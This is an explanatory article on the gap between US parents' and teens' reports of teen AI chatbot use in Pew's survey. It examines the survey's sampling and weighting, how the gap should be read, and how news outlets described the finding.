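# The gap between parents' and teens' reports of teen AI chatbot use in Pew's February 2026 study

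## How Pew surveyed parents and teens

In autumn 2025, 51% of US parents of 13- to 17-year-olds told the Pew Research Center that their teen uses AI chatbots, while 64% of the teens said they do.

Pew is a nonpartisan American research organisation that runs opinion polls and takes no policy positions. An AI chatbot is a program that answers in conversation, and Pew's questions use ChatGPT, Copilot and Character.ai as examples. *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025) reports that 59% of US teens use ChatGPT, the most widely used chatbot, and 23% use Google's Gemini, the second most widely used. It also reports that about three in ten teens use a chatbot every day.

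In Pew's survey, 64% of teens said they use chatbots, while 51% of parents said their teen does. The difference is 13 percentage points, the unit for subtracting one percentage from another. In relative terms, the teens' figure is about a quarter higher than the parents'. CBS News called the 13-point difference a "perception gap" in *Teens are using AI frequently in their daily lives*.

Both figures come from questionnaires, and Pew collected no usage logs. The teens' 64% is therefore a self-report, and a teen can misremember or hold something back. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) contrasts parents' perceptions with "what teens are actually doing", which is a little stronger than the data support.

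The polling company Ipsos ran the survey for Pew from September 25 to October 9, 2025. Pew published the teens' figure of 64% on December 9, 2025, in Faverio and Sidoti's report, and the parents' figure of 51% on February 24, 2026, in McClain and colleagues' report, which repeats the 64%. Both figures come from the same survey, so they describe teens' chatbot use in autumn 2025, not in February 2026. Pew had never before asked teens about their use of chatbots in general, so it has no earlier figure for comparison.

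### How a pair entered the sample

Ipsos found the families through its KnowledgePanel, a standing group of adults who have agreed to take surveys online. *Frequency and Predictors of Adolescent Worry for School Gun Violence*, which used the same panel in 2022, gives the panel's size as 60,000 adults. People can join only by invitation. Since 2009 Ipsos has invited people at addresses picked at random from the US Postal Service's delivery list; before that it dialled random telephone numbers. McClain and colleagues write that the postal list may cover as much as 98% of the population, though some studies put the coverage in the low 90s. Ipsos also gives members without internet access a connection and, if necessary, a device. A panel made up only of households already online would probably contain too many chatbot users.

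The panel members here are the parents. Ipsos reached the teens through them, in these steps:

1. In an earlier survey, panel members had said whether they had a child aged 13 to 17. From those who did, Ipsos drew a random sample of 3,516 and invited them by email.
2. Of these, 2,331 responded. Ipsos asked them again whether they had a child in the age range, and 2,067 confirmed it.
3. If a household had more than one teen of the right age, Ipsos chose one at random and asked the parent to think about that teen only.
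4. The parent answered questions about the teen and said whether Ipsos could contact him or her.
5. If the parent agreed, the teen filled in a separate questionnaire.

The random choice in the third step stops parents from picking the child they know best. It also means that the parent and the teen both answer about the same teen. In its methodology, Pew calls the parent and teen surveyed in each household a dyad, or pair. Ipsos counted a survey as complete only when both had finished, and 1,458 pairs did.

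Only one parent per household took part, and 968 of the 1,458 were women. The figures don't include what any other parent knew. A father who chose "not sure" may well live with a mother who could have answered.

Pew had used this design before. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2023) describes a survey of 1,316 parent-teen pairs from spring 2022, and Pew Research Center's *Methodology* for the autumn 2023 survey describes another 1,453 pairs, both from the same panel. Interviewing pairs makes it possible to check each parent's answer against their own teen's. However, the 51% is an overall percentage for all parents and the 64% is one for all teens, so neither comes from matching answers within pairs.

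### Weighting, margin of error and response rates

Ipsos invited more Black and Hispanic parents than their share of the population would call for, a practice called oversampling, so that results for these smaller groups would be based on enough people. It also paid non-Hispanic Black panel members $40 for a completed survey, instead of the usual $10, and sent an extra reminder to Hispanic panel members who had not replied. The final sample included 295 Black and 467 Hispanic parents, together just over half of the total.

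Unweighted, that sample would not represent the country, so the analysts gave each person a weight, a number that sets how much their answers count. They first based each parent's weight on the chance of that parent joining the panel and being invited to this survey, which corrected for the oversampling. They then adjusted the weights repeatedly until the sample matched census figures for parents of teens on age and gender, race and ethnicity, region, education, household income, household size and a few other traits.

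The analysts weighted teens separately from parents because one parent can have several teens. Each teen's weight starts from the parent's weight and corrects for the choice of one teen per household. A teen with two siblings in the age range had a one-in-three chance of selection, and so counts for more. The analysts then adjusted the weights to match census figures for 13- to 17-year-olds who live with their parents.

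The margin of error, which allows for chance in who was sampled, is plus or minus 3.3 percentage points for each of the two full samples. Pew uses a 95% confidence level, meaning that if Ipsos repeated the survey many times with new samples, about 95% of the results would fall within 3.3 points of the figure for the whole population. This gives a range of about 48% to 54% for the parents' 51%, and about 61% to 67% for the teens' 64%. A simple random sample of 1,458 people would have a margin of about 2.6 points. Most of the difference comes from the weighting, because estimates are less precise when some people count for much more than others. The margins are wider for smaller groups, such as low-income families.

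The margin of error reflects only random sampling error, not errors from question wording or from people not answering.

Of the 3,516 parents invited, 264 had no child of the right age. A total of 1,458 of the other 3,252 completed the survey along with their teen, a response rate of 45%. About 8% of the people Ipsos approached had joined the panel from which these parents were drawn, and 33% of those who joined were still active when the survey began. Multiplying these two rates by the 45% response rate gives a cumulative response rate of 1.2%.

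A rate that low does not by itself make the figures wrong. It biases them if the people who drop out would have answered differently from the people who stay. Weighting corrects for differences in income, region or race, but it can do little about traits that no census records, such as how closely a parent follows what a teenager does online.

### The two questions

Parents and teens got similar questions about use, but not identical ones. Pew Research Center (2026) published the wording together with the results:

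| | Parents | Teens |
|---|---|---|
| Question about AI chatbots | "As far as you know, does your teen ever use" them? | "Do you ever use" one? |
| Possible answers | Yes, no, not sure | Yes, no |
| Number who got the question | 1,401 of 1,458 | 1,380 of 1,458 |
| "Yes", among those who got the question | 53% | 67% |
| "Yes", among all | 51% | 64% |

Both questions give the same three chatbots as examples, and both use the word "ever", so a teen who tried ChatGPT twice counts the same as one who uses it all afternoon. When Ipsos asked the teens who use chatbots how often they use them, 28% chose the lowest option, less often than several times a week.

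The phrase "as far as you know" lets parents answer from incomplete knowledge, and the third option, "not sure", is there for those who don't know. Of all parents, 28% chose it. Teens had no such option, which is reasonable because people generally know whether they have used a chatbot. They could leave the question blank, but fewer than 0.5% did. The two questions therefore measure different things, parents' knowledge and teens' behavior. The "not sure" answers lower the parents' figure of 51%, while teens had no similar option to lower their 64%.

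The last two rows of the table differ because Ipsos did not ask everyone about chatbot use. It first asked whether people had heard "a lot", "a little" or "nothing at all" about AI chatbots. Those who had heard nothing, 4% of parents and 5% of teens, skipped the question about use. Pew still counts them in the published percentages, so 53% of the 96% of parents who had heard of chatbots becomes 51% of all parents, and 67% of the 95% of teens who had heard of them becomes 64% of all teens.

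For teens, this means treating anyone who has heard nothing about chatbots as a non-user. Faverio and Sidoti do the same, since their 36% of teens who do not use chatbots combines the 31% who answered "no" with the 5% who did not get the question. This is less clearly right for parents, because a mother who has never heard of chatbots cannot report that her son uses one, even though he may. Counting only the people who got the question changes the gap only slightly, from 13 points to 14.

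### The families without consent

Of the 2,067 eligible parents, 609 do not appear in the results. Among their teens, 112 never started the questionnaire and 45 gave up partway. Pew dropped three more pairs for skipping a third or more of the questions. The other 449 parents, 22% of those eligible, did not give consent for Ipsos to contact their teen. Pew counts them among the people who broke off before the end, so some may have closed the survey when they reached the consent request.

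In Pew's survey, about nine in ten teens took part once their parent had agreed, so pairs were lost mainly because parents did not agree. *Parent-Teen Sexual Health Communication and Teens' Health Information and Service Seeking* used AmeriSpeak, another US panel with random recruitment, in 2022. In that survey, 777 parents finished but only 522 teens did, mostly because teens whose parents had agreed did not complete it.

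Pew excludes incomplete pairs, so the 449 families are missing from both the parents' and the teens' figures. Their absence distorts the gap only if parents and teens in those families would have disagreed more, or less, than those in the families included, and either is plausible.

The missing parents may be the less involved ones, since a parent who pays little attention to a teenager's life online may also have little interest in a request to interview the teenager. If so, including them would make the gap wider than 13 points, because they would often answer "not sure" about a teen who uses chatbots every day. Some research on consent suggests this pattern. Koning and van der Rijst (2026), in *The Change From Passive to Active Parental Consent on Sample Composition*, cite earlier work that links consent to teens' sense that their parents take an interest in them. *Observational research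 with adolescents* cites a depression screening programme in which a consent requirement disproportionately excluded high-risk students.

The parents missing from the survey may instead be protective. They may not want a stranger questioning their child, and they may also watch the child's phone closely or forbid chatbots outright. If so, parent and teen would mostly give the same answer, and leaving these families out would make the gap look wider than it is.

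Koning and van der Rijst found signs of both types in a study of alcohol use among 691 Dutch pupils. At first, pupils could take part unless their parents objected, but a year later their parents had to give active consent. Only 51% of the pupils stayed in. Those who dropped out were more often girls, were older, and reported laxer rules about drinking at home. In one analysis they also felt closer to their parents, but that difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for the other factors. The researchers suggest, speculatively, that some parents were shielding their children while others left the decision to the children. The evidence applies only loosely to Pew's survey, because questions about drinking are more sensitive than questions about technology, and Dutch pupils aged 16 and over could decline for themselves.

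Pew's weights address part of the problem. *Parents' views of psychological research with children* lists higher socioeconomic status among the traits associated with consent, and Pew weights for household income. It also weights for teens' age and gender, so a shortage of older girls would not bias the results much. But the weights don't cover closeness and supervision, the traits most likely to affect whether a parent knows about a teen's chatbot use.

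A rough calculation, ignoring the weights, shows how much the missing families could change the gap. Including all 449 would bring the total to 1,907 pairs, and they would make up a little under a quarter of it. If parents and teens in those families reported use at the same rate, the overall gap would shrink from 13 points to about 10. If their gap were twice as wide as in the published sample, the overall gap would grow to about 16. The gap would disappear only if parents in those families reported teen chatbot use at a rate 42 points higher than their teens did, which is hard to imagine. The 1,185 invited panel members who never answered the first question are a larger unknown, because Pew cannot say how many of them had a teenager at home.

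## What the 13-point gap measures

The 13-point perception gap is the percentage of all surveyed teens who say they use AI chatbots (64%) minus the percentage of all surveyed parents who say their teen does (51%). Calculating it doesn't require matching parents to their own teens.

The 13-point gap is the difference between the overall percentages of teens and parents who report that the teen uses chatbots, not the share of families in which parent and teen disagree. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *What parents say about their teen’s AI use*, write that the teens' figure is "13 percentage points higher than what their parents say", which sounds as if each teen was compared with their own parent. CBS News reported in its headline that "many parents aren't aware", which is a claim about individual parents. The two overall percentages give only a range for how many such parents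 there could be.

### Points and percent

In Pew's study, 64% of teens said they use AI chatbots, while 51% of parents said their teen does. The parents' figure is 13 percentage points lower, or about a fifth lower in relative terms. A common mistake is to call the gap 13 percent. *Are parents underestimating their teens' use of AI chatbots?* (Gryboski, 2026), a news article from three days after Pew's report, describes the parents' answers as "an underestimation of 13%". A figure 13% lower than the teens' would be about 56%.

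The difference between points and percent matters most when comparing surveys from different years, since chatbot use may keep rising. If 95% of teens and 82% of parents said yes in a later survey, the gap would still be 13 points, but the parents' figure would be only about 14% lower than the teens'. If the figures were 20% and 7%, the gap would again be 13 points, but the parents' figure would be 65% lower.

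### What 100 families could look like

If 100 pairs of one parent and one teen answered in the same proportions as Pew's respondents, 64 teens would say they use chatbots, and 51 parents would say their teen does. The other 49 parents include those who answered "not sure", so a parent in this group is not necessarily mistaken. The arithmetic also depends on the teens' answers being correct.

The letters in this table stand for the numbers that Pew has not published:

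| | Parent says teen uses chatbots | Parent does not say so | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teen says yes | A | B | 64 |
| Teen does not say yes | C | D | 36 |
| Total | 51 | 49 | 100 |

A and B add up to 64, and A and C add up to 51. Subtracting the second sum from the first gives B − C = 13, so the gap is the percentage of families where only the teen says yes minus the percentage where only the parent does. The same gap could result from B = 13 and C = 0 or from B = 23 and C = 10.

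The totals also limit how large B and C can be. B is always 13 more than C, and C cannot be less than 0, so B is at least 13. Only 49 parents did not say yes, so B is at most 49 and C is at most 36.

With the fewest possible mismatches, the table looks like this:

| | Parent says teen uses chatbots | Parent does not say so | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teen says yes | 51 | 13 | 64 |
| Teen does not say yes | 0 | 36 | 36 |
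| Total | 51 | 49 | 100 |

Every parent who says yes is right, and the parent's and teen's answers fail to match in only 13 families. With the most possible mismatches, it looks like this:

| | Parent says teen uses chatbots | Parent does not say so | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teen says yes | 15 | 49 | 64 |
| Teen does not say yes | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| Total | 51 | 49 | 100 |

Now the parent's and teen's answers don't match in 85 families. Only 15 of the 64 teens who use chatbots have a parent who says so, while every teen who doesn't use them has a parent who thinks the teen does. Both tables give the same 13-point gap.

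The second table is mathematically possible but hard to believe, because parents would have to be wrong far more often than if they had guessed. A more realistic worst case is that parents' answers are unrelated to their teen's actual use. Then 51% of parents would say yes whether or not their teen used chatbots. Out of 100 families, both would say yes in 33, only the teen in 31, only the parent in 18 and neither in 18. Parents presumably do better than that, which would put B somewhere between 13 and 31, but Pew has not reported anything that confirms this assumption.

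So the gap shows that at least 13 in 100 parents do not report chatbot use that their teen does report. It does not show that 13% of parents are unaware of their teen's use. Out of every 64 teens who use chatbots, the number whose parents do not report it is at least 13, or about 20%, and at most 49, or about 77%. If parents' answers were unrelated to their teens', it would be about half. The CBS News headline is defensible even at the minimum, since "many" can fairly describe a fifth.

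A small gap would not prove that parents are well informed either. In the same survey, 996 teens said they use TikTok and 962 parents said their teen does, according to counts Pew published in April 2026. The gap is about 2 percentage points before weighting, but parent and teen could have given different answers in as few as 34 or as many as 958 of the 1,458 pairs. Most parents probably do know whether their teen uses TikTok, but the similar totals cannot show that.

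The numbers in the chatbot tables are approximate, partly because they are rounded. A published 64% can mean anything from 63.5% to 64.5%, and 51% anything from 50.5% to 51.5%, so the unrounded gap is between 12 and 14 points.

Weighting also makes the tables less exact. Of the 1,458 teens, 894 (61%) said they use chatbots, and the weights raise this to the published 64%. For parents' answers about TikTok, the weights lower 66% to 63%. A true table of pairs needs a single weight for each pair, but parents and teens have separate weights, so the two members of a pair can count for different amounts. If Pew's analysts used the teens' weights throughout, the parents' 51% could shift a little, and the limits for B and C would shift with it.

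### Whether chance could explain the gap

Each of the two percentages has a margin of error of 3.3 points. For two independent samples, the margin of error for the difference is √(3.3² + 3.3²), or about 4.7 points, which puts the 13-point gap in a range from about 8 to 18. If there were no gap among US parents and teens as a whole, a difference this large would occur by chance less than once in a million surveys.

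The two samples are not independent, because Ipsos reached each teen through a parent. If it happened to draw too many families in which teens use chatbots openly, both the teens' and the parents' figures would be too high, and subtracting one from the other would remove much of the error. The more often parents and teens in the same family give the same answer, the more of the error cancels, and the smaller the margin of error for the gap.

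The letters in the first table make this precise. If B and C are fractions of all pairs (0.13 instead of 13 in 100), the standard error of the gap, meaning the typical size of its chance error, is

√[(B + C − (B − C)²) / 1,458]

The margin of error at 95% confidence is 1.96 times that. B − C is fixed at 0.13, so the margin depends only on B + C, the share of pairs whose answers fail to match. The formula assumes a simple random sample. Weighting widens Pew's published margins by a little over a quarter, and applying the same increase here gives these rough results:

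| | Only the teen says yes | Only the parent says yes | Margin of error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest mismatches | 13 in 100 | 0 in 100 | About 2 points |
| Answers unrelated | 31 in 100 | 18 in 100 | About 4.5 points |
| Most mismatches | 49 in 100 | 36 in 100 | About 6 points |

The margin in the middle row is close to 4.7, as expected, because unrelated answers behave like independent samples. If parents know anything about their teens' chatbot use, the true margin is smaller. Even in the last row, where parents are wrong far more often than they would be by guessing, the gap would be at least 7 points. Sampling error therefore cannot explain the gap, however often parents' and teens' answers match.

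### The missing matched figure

Pew could fill in the table with one number from its paired answers, the share of pairs in which parent and teen both say yes. If that share were 45 in 100, for example, subtraction would give 19 families where only the teen says yes, 6 where only the parent does and 30 where neither does.

McClain and colleagues do not give this number. Their topline lists the survey's questions with the percentage who chose each answer. It has separate parts for parents and teens, and nothing links the two.

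Research on children's internet use has dealt with the same distinction for years. *FAQ 38*, a research methods guide from the London School of Economics, separates comparisons on the "aggregate level" from those on the "individual level". Its example of an aggregate comparison is the SAFT project on internet safety, which surveyed parents and children as separate groups. The comparison Pew published is also aggregate. The guide's example of an individual comparison is UK Children Go Online, a British study that matched answers within families.

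The guide also gives an example from Iceland of what matching can reveal. Among teenagers there who had never been drunk, 14% had had sexual intercourse, compared with 83% of those who had been drunk 20 times or more. Overall percentages for drinking and for sex could not have revealed that link, because they do not show whether the same teenagers did both. Similarly, Pew's 64% and 51% do not show whether the parents who report chatbot use are the parents of the teens who report it.

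Pew compared parents and teens as groups again in April 2026, when it published more results from the same 1,458 pairs. Pew Research Center's *What parents say about their teen’s uses of social media* reports that 44% of parents whose teen uses TikTok think the teen spends too much time on it, while 28% of teens who use TikTok think so about themselves. This comparison is even further from a matched one than the chatbot comparison, which covers all the pairs on both sides. The 44% comes from the 962 parents who said their teen uses TikTok, and the 28% from the 996 teens who said they do, and these are not necessarily the same families. A teen who uses TikTok without a parent's knowledge counts towards the second figure only.

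Outside researchers could do the matching themselves if they had the data. Bertoni and Keeter (2021) explain in *How to access Pew Research Center survey data* that Pew usually makes its datasets free to download, but only after it has finished its own reporting on a study, prepared the files and removed anything that could identify respondents. The delay varies from study to study.

As of early December 2026, Pew does not appear to have released the data from this survey or any matched analysis of it. The methodology page, last edited on March 10, 2026, offers the report and the topline for download, but no dataset. According to notes in the April topline, Pew was still holding additional questions, so it may not have finished its own reporting by then. Given its usual practice, Pew will likely release the data later.

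Matched figures do exist for other surveys. *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (2026) cites a finding that 64% of parents did not know their teen had used generative AI. Pew's 64% is the share of teens who use chatbots, so the two numbers are the same only by coincidence. The finding about parents comes from a different survey and cannot supply the figures missing from Pew's table.

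A table matching each teen's answer with their parent's would settle the question. It would have two rows, for teens who use chatbots and teens who do not, and four columns, for parents who say their teen uses them, say their teen does not, are not sure, or have never heard of chatbots. It would show how many teens who use chatbots have a parent who knows, and whether the other parents are unsure or wrong. The survey is large enough to give a useful answer. Pew reports a margin of error of 4.2 points for the 908 teens who use Instagram, and the margin for the 894 who use chatbots should be about the same.

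## Parents who are unsure and parents who are mistaken

Most of the parents who did not report chatbot use did not deny it either. Pew Research Center (2026) gives this breakdown for all parents and all teens:

| | Parents, about their teen | Teens, about themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Uses chatbots | 51% | 64% |
| Does not use chatbots | 18% | 31% |
| Not sure | 28% | Not an option |
| Has never heard of chatbots | 4% | 5% |

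The parents' column adds up to 101 because of rounding.

The 13-point gap uses only the top row, so it groups together all parents who gave any other answer. A parent who answers "no" has a belief about their teen that may be right or wrong. A parent who answers "not sure" is uninformed but not mistaken, and one who has never heard of chatbots doesn't know there is anything to ask about.

The share of parents who say their teen does not use chatbots (18%) is half the share of teens who do not use them (36%, from 31% plus 5%). If many parents wrongly believed that their teens did not use chatbots, the share saying "no" would probably be above 36%.

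Even if all 18% of parents who said "no" were wrong, they would make up only 28% of the families in which the teen uses chatbots. The true number is probably lower, since 64% of all teens use chatbots and so only about 12 of every 18 such parents would be wrong if they had answered at random. Some may also have meant only that they hadn't seen their teen use one, since the question began "as far as you know".

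### What "underestimate" assumes

Several news reports described the result as an underestimate. The Hill, quoted in MD Psych Foundation's *Survey shows parents underestimate their teenagers’ use of AI chatbots* (2026), reported that parents "underestimated such usage", and Gryboski used the same verb. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. 64% of teens use chatbots.
2. 51% of parents say that their teen uses chatbots.
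3. A parent who does not say "yes" is in effect estimating that their teen does not use chatbots.
4. Parents therefore put teens' use at 51%, which is too low.

The 64% comes from teens' self-reports, but they would have to overstate their use by 13 points to undo the conclusion that parents underestimate it. The 51% is a count of parents' answers. The weak premise is that every parent who doesn't say "yes" is underestimating, because it treats "not sure" as "no". If a father is asked whether his daughter ate lunch at school today and says he isn't sure, he hasn't underestimated how much she eats, because he hasn't given an estimate.

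The premise also leads to a contradiction. If "not sure" counts as a failure to report use, it can equally count as a failure to report non-use. Only 18% of parents say their teen does not use chatbots, while 36% of teens do not, so parents would also be underestimating non-use by 18 points. They cannot underestimate both use and non-use, since every teen either uses chatbots or doesn't. The two shortfalls, 13 and 18 points, add up to 31, roughly the percentage of parents who are unsure or have never heard of chatbots, because they come from treating those parents' lack of an answer as two opposite errors.

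Gryboski goes further, writing that parents underestimate "the extent to which their children use AI". Pew asked teens how often they use chatbots, but the questions it has published for parents cover only whether the teen ever uses them. A parent who thinks their teen occasionally asks a chatbot a homework question would still have answered correctly if the teen talks to one every evening.

### Three ways to treat "not sure"

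The parents' overall figure can be too low, too high or about right, depending on how an analyst treats the roughly 32 in 100 parents who gave no definite answer. The analyst can count them as "no", exclude them, or divide them between "yes" and "no". If *q* is the fraction counted as "yes", the parents' figure is 51 + 32*q*.

| Treatment of the 32 | Parents' "yes" figure | Compared with the teens' 64% |
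|---|---|---|
| Count them all as "no" | 51% | 13 points lower |
| Divide them, 13 "yes" and 19 "no" | 64% | The same |
| Divide them in half | 67% | 3 points higher |
| Divide them at the teens' own rate of use | About 71% | About 7 points higher |
| Drop them | 74% | 10 points higher |

Counting all unsure parents as "no" produces the published gap. This correctly describes what parents report, since 51% reported use and the rest did not. But using it to estimate how many teens use chatbots assumes that no teen with an unsure parent does, which is very hard to believe when nearly two-thirds of all teens do.

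Dropping the unsure parents leaves 69 in every 100, of whom 51, or 74%, say "yes". Parents now appear to overestimate use by 10 points. This assumes that the unsure parents would split the same way as those who gave an answer. One reason to doubt this is that a parent can confidently say "yes" after seeing ChatGPT once on a teenager's laptop, but no single observation can establish a "no". Parents whose teens don't use chatbots may therefore be more likely to end up unsure. The 74% also excludes nearly a third of the families, while the teens' 64% includes all of them. A fair comparison would exclude the teens of unsure parents too, which requires figures that match each parent's answer to their teen's.

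The published percentages are compatible with no parent in the survey being mistaken, though they don't prove it. If every definite answer is right, the 51 parents who say "yes" account for 51 of the 64 teens who use chatbots, and the other 13 must be the children of the 32 parents who are unsure or have never heard of chatbots. About 41% of the teens in this second group would then use chatbots, which is well below the 64% for all teens but not implausibly low if parents can be sure of a "yes" more easily than a "no".

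Any other way of dividing the unsure parents needs its own justification. Splitting them in half assumes that their teens are equally likely to use chatbots or not. Applying the teens' rate of 64% assumes that a parent's uncertainty is unrelated to whether the teen uses chatbots. Without matched figures from Pew, all of these divisions remain assumptions.

An earlier survey did match parents' answers with those of their own teens. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that advises families on media and technology, had Ipsos survey 1,045 pairs of parents and teens aged 13 to 18 in spring 2024. *The Dawn of the AI Era* (Madden, Calvin and colleagues, 2024) reports that 763 of the teens had used some form of generative AI, meaning software that produces text, images or video. Of those teens' parents, 37% said their child had used it, 39% were not sure and 23% said their child had not. Some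 parents were therefore mistaken, and Pew's sample very likely includes some mistaken parents too, but in the earlier survey unsure parents were clearly more common.

Those percentages can't be applied directly to Pew's families. If only 37% of the parents of Pew's chatbot users had said "yes", they would account for about 24 of the 51 "yes" answers per 100 parents. The other 27 would have to come from parents of the 36 teens who do not use chatbots, so three-quarters of those parents would be wrongly reporting use. Madden and colleagues also asked about a broader category that included search engines with AI-generated results, and a parent might reasonably not think of a web search as using AI. Among parents of users in Pew's study, too, more may be unsure than mistaken.

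### The words for the finding

Descriptions of the 2024 survey already differed in whether they counted unsure parents as unaware. The Star's *Nearly a quarter of US parents are unaware* (2024) applied "unaware" only to the 23% who wrongly said "no". Madden and colleagues wrote that "most parents are in the dark", which is true only if the unsure are included, bringing the share to more than 60%. Deseret News (2024) reported the groups separately, saying that 23% "falsely thought" their kids did not use AI and that 39% weren't sure. *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* says that 64% of parents "did not know", which does not distinguish between the two groups.

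In the Pew study, McClain and colleagues describe a "gap between parents' perceptions and what teens are actually doing". "Perceptions" suits the parents who answered "yes" or "no", but it is an odd word for the 28% who said they didn't know. A chart heading in the same report is more exact: "About half of parents say their teen uses chatbots, but some are unsure".

CBS News wrote that many parents "aren't aware", which is better supported than "underestimate" because a parent can be unaware by being either unsure or mistaken. But "aren't aware" could mean that parents don't know whether their teen uses chatbots, or that their teen uses them and the parents don't know it. The 28% of parents who were unsure directly support the first claim. The second also depends on the teens' answers, and the totals give only a minimum of 13 in 100 for it.

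The headline of Angelo's (2026) Fortune article, *More than half of teens are using AI for schoolwork*, continues "and many parents don't know it". That goes beyond the survey, because none of the questions Pew has published asks parents whether their teen uses chatbots for schoolwork, only whether they would be okay with it. Angelo also writes that some teens "are shielding their AI use from their parents", then adds "or at least using the technology without their knowledge". The figures support only the second wording, since they don't measure concealment. To Angelo's credit, the article quotes Monica Anderson, one of the Pew study's authors, saying that close to three in ten parents were not sure.

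A BBC article by Thomas Germain went furthest in calling parents mistaken. Business Ghana reposted it as *Parents think they know how kids use AI. They don't*, and QOSHE carried it as *Parents are totally wrong about how kids use AI* (2026). Both headlines describe parents as confidently wrong, but the text says they have "no idea what's going on", which is nearly the opposite, since people with no idea do not think they know. Germain reports that 51% of parents said their teen uses chatbots and 64% of teens said they do, but he omits the 28% of parents who were unsure, the figure that fits the headlines worst. The Pew figures give little support to the headlines, though the article also draws on a Common Sense Media study.

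### The case for "underestimate"

The word has a practical defence. An unsure parent cannot respond to chatbot use without knowing about it, and in that respect is no better placed than a parent who wrongly says "no". Axios' *AI's parent-teen knowledge gap* (2024) makes the general point that efforts to protect children from risky technology often falter because adults don't understand what children are doing with it. Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's internet use at the London School of Economics, says in Newswav's *Should parents worry about their children using AI?* that parents need to understand how their children use AI to anticipate problems. From this point of view, counting "not sure" as "no" is the cautious choice. It measures how many parents are in a position to act, and 51% may even overstate that number.

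Pew's comparison may be too generous to parents because knowing that a teen uses chatbots is only a small part of what a parent would need to know. Amber Childs, a psychologist at the Yale School of Medicine, told CBS News that the question should be how teens use the technology, not whether they do. She wants parents to find out whether a teen is turning to a chatbot for lack of other support. A parent can correctly answer "yes" to Pew's question without knowing this.

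But this argument is about the consequences of not knowing, which "don't know" already covers. "Underestimate" adds that parents have a figure or a belief in mind and that it is too low, which the 28% did not tell Pew. The distinction also matters in practice, because a parent who is unsure has a reason to ask the teen, whereas one who is certain the answer is "no" does not. A parent can also set a rule about chatbots, or explain their risks, without knowing whether the teen has ever used one. Pew asked parents whether they talk with their teen about chatbots, but it has not published how the unsure parents answered.

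## Why parents' and teens' answers differ

McClain and colleagues report the gap but don't test any explanation for it, so the evidence has to come from other research, much of it about other subjects. More than one explanation may be true, even in the same family. More parents were unsure (28%) than said "no" (18%), so a good explanation has to account for parents who don't know as well as those who are wrong.

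### Use that leaves little to see

From across a room, a teenager typing to a chatbot looks the same as one texting a friend. *What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, September 2026) argues that parents notice only the kinds of use that leave a visible trace. The study compares what teenagers and parents write on the discussion site Reddit.

The researchers collected 3.2 million posts from two forums for teenagers and six for parents, dating from January 2023 to July 2026. They searched these for chatbot names and words such as "AI" and "bot". A language model then picked out the posts about young people's use of AI companions, meaning chatbots used for social, emotional or romantic conversation. This left 1,628 posts, 1,489 from the teenagers' forums and 139 from the parents'. Three people read a sample of these to develop categories, and a language model applied the categories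 to all the posts. A post could fall into several categories or none.

| Subject of the post | Teenagers' posts | Parents' posts |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI for emotional support or advice | 31% | 19% |
| Using AI for romance or sex | 25% | 36% |
| Sexual or age-inappropriate content as a risk | 6% | 47% |
| Attachment or dependence as a risk | 19% | 16% |
| Emotional support as a benefit | 27% | 5% |

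Berkane and colleagues explain the pattern by the two ways parents can find out about chatbot use. Parents can notice effects outside the conversation when a teenager chats for hours every night, and they mention dependence almost as often as teenagers do. They can also read the chat, where sexual messages stand out, and they mention those most. A teenager complaining about a fight with a friend leaves neither kind of evidence, because the conversation looks like any other.

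The difference between 27% and 5% is too large to be due to chance, even with only 139 posts from parents. Seven of those posts named emotional support as a benefit, and even with a margin of error the parents' share would be at most about 10%. But 27 of the parents' posts discussed young people turning to AI for support or advice, about four times as many as called it a benefit, so the low share doesn't show that parents overlook this use. Much of the difference may be because parents and teens disagree about whether such support is good for a child.

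The two sets of posts also differ in ways unrelated to visibility. Parents usually post on these forums when something has gone wrong, which inflates the share of posts about risks, and many write about young children. Nobody verified that posters in the teenagers' forums were teenagers, and Reddit users do not represent families in general.

A more basic problem with using the study to explain Pew's gap is that parents who post about a child's AI companion have usually already found out about it, while parents who suspect nothing have no reason to post. The study can therefore show what informed parents notice, but not why other parents are uninformed. It also excludes posts about using a chatbot only for homework or searching. Parents named general assistants such as ChatGPT about as often as teenagers did (22% of posts against 20%), but named companion apps half as often (24% against 49%).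 The argument about hidden use is therefore weakest for ChatGPT, the chatbot that most teens in Pew's survey use.

A simpler reason a parent might see nothing is that many young users hardly use chatbots, according to records from children's phones. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth* (Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median user spent about 11 seconds (0.18 minutes) a day in AI apps. The average was 2.37 minutes because a small group used them heavily, in some cases for more than 40 minutes a day. *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues, 2026) analyses what 3,363 children and teenagers typed into such apps between January and September 2025, just before Pew's survey. Half of them used the apps on four days or fewer out of 273. On a typical day of use, they sent six messages.

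Those figures probably understate use. They cover phones and tablets, so they miss homework done on a laptop, and the typing study recorded only what users entered through an optional keyboard. The families were also unusual because they had all installed Aura, a paid app for monitoring children's devices. Even so, a parent could easily miss a few short conversations over nine months without the teenager hiding anything.

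### What parental controls show

Parents can learn about use they never witness if software reports it to them. As of April 2026, most controls on chatbots did little reporting. *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* describes them as mainly ways to decide whether, when and where a child can use AI:

- Google's Family Link lets a parent turn access to Gemini on or off, and Google requires a parent's consent.
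- Apple's Screen Time can block the company's own AI features and its ChatGPT extension.
- Microsoft's Family Safety can block Copilot, both as an app and in search results.
- Amazon's controls for the children's version of Alexa+ let parents monitor content and time as well as limit them.

OpenAI had also announced that it would alert parents to some of their teens' behaviour on ChatGPT. Most of the 24 parents interviewed for the study wanted alerts of this kind, such as a text message when a child asks about a sensitive topic.

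A parent who receives a consent request learns that the child wants to use a chatbot. An off switch is less informative, because a parent has to know about the chatbot before looking for the switch. Families can also pay for Aura, which shows parents how a child uses a device and can send them notifications. It cost between $5 and $16 a month when Maheux and colleagues collected their data. Reading a child's conversations has limits too, as one parent on Reddit acknowledged after realising that their daughter was deleting her chats.

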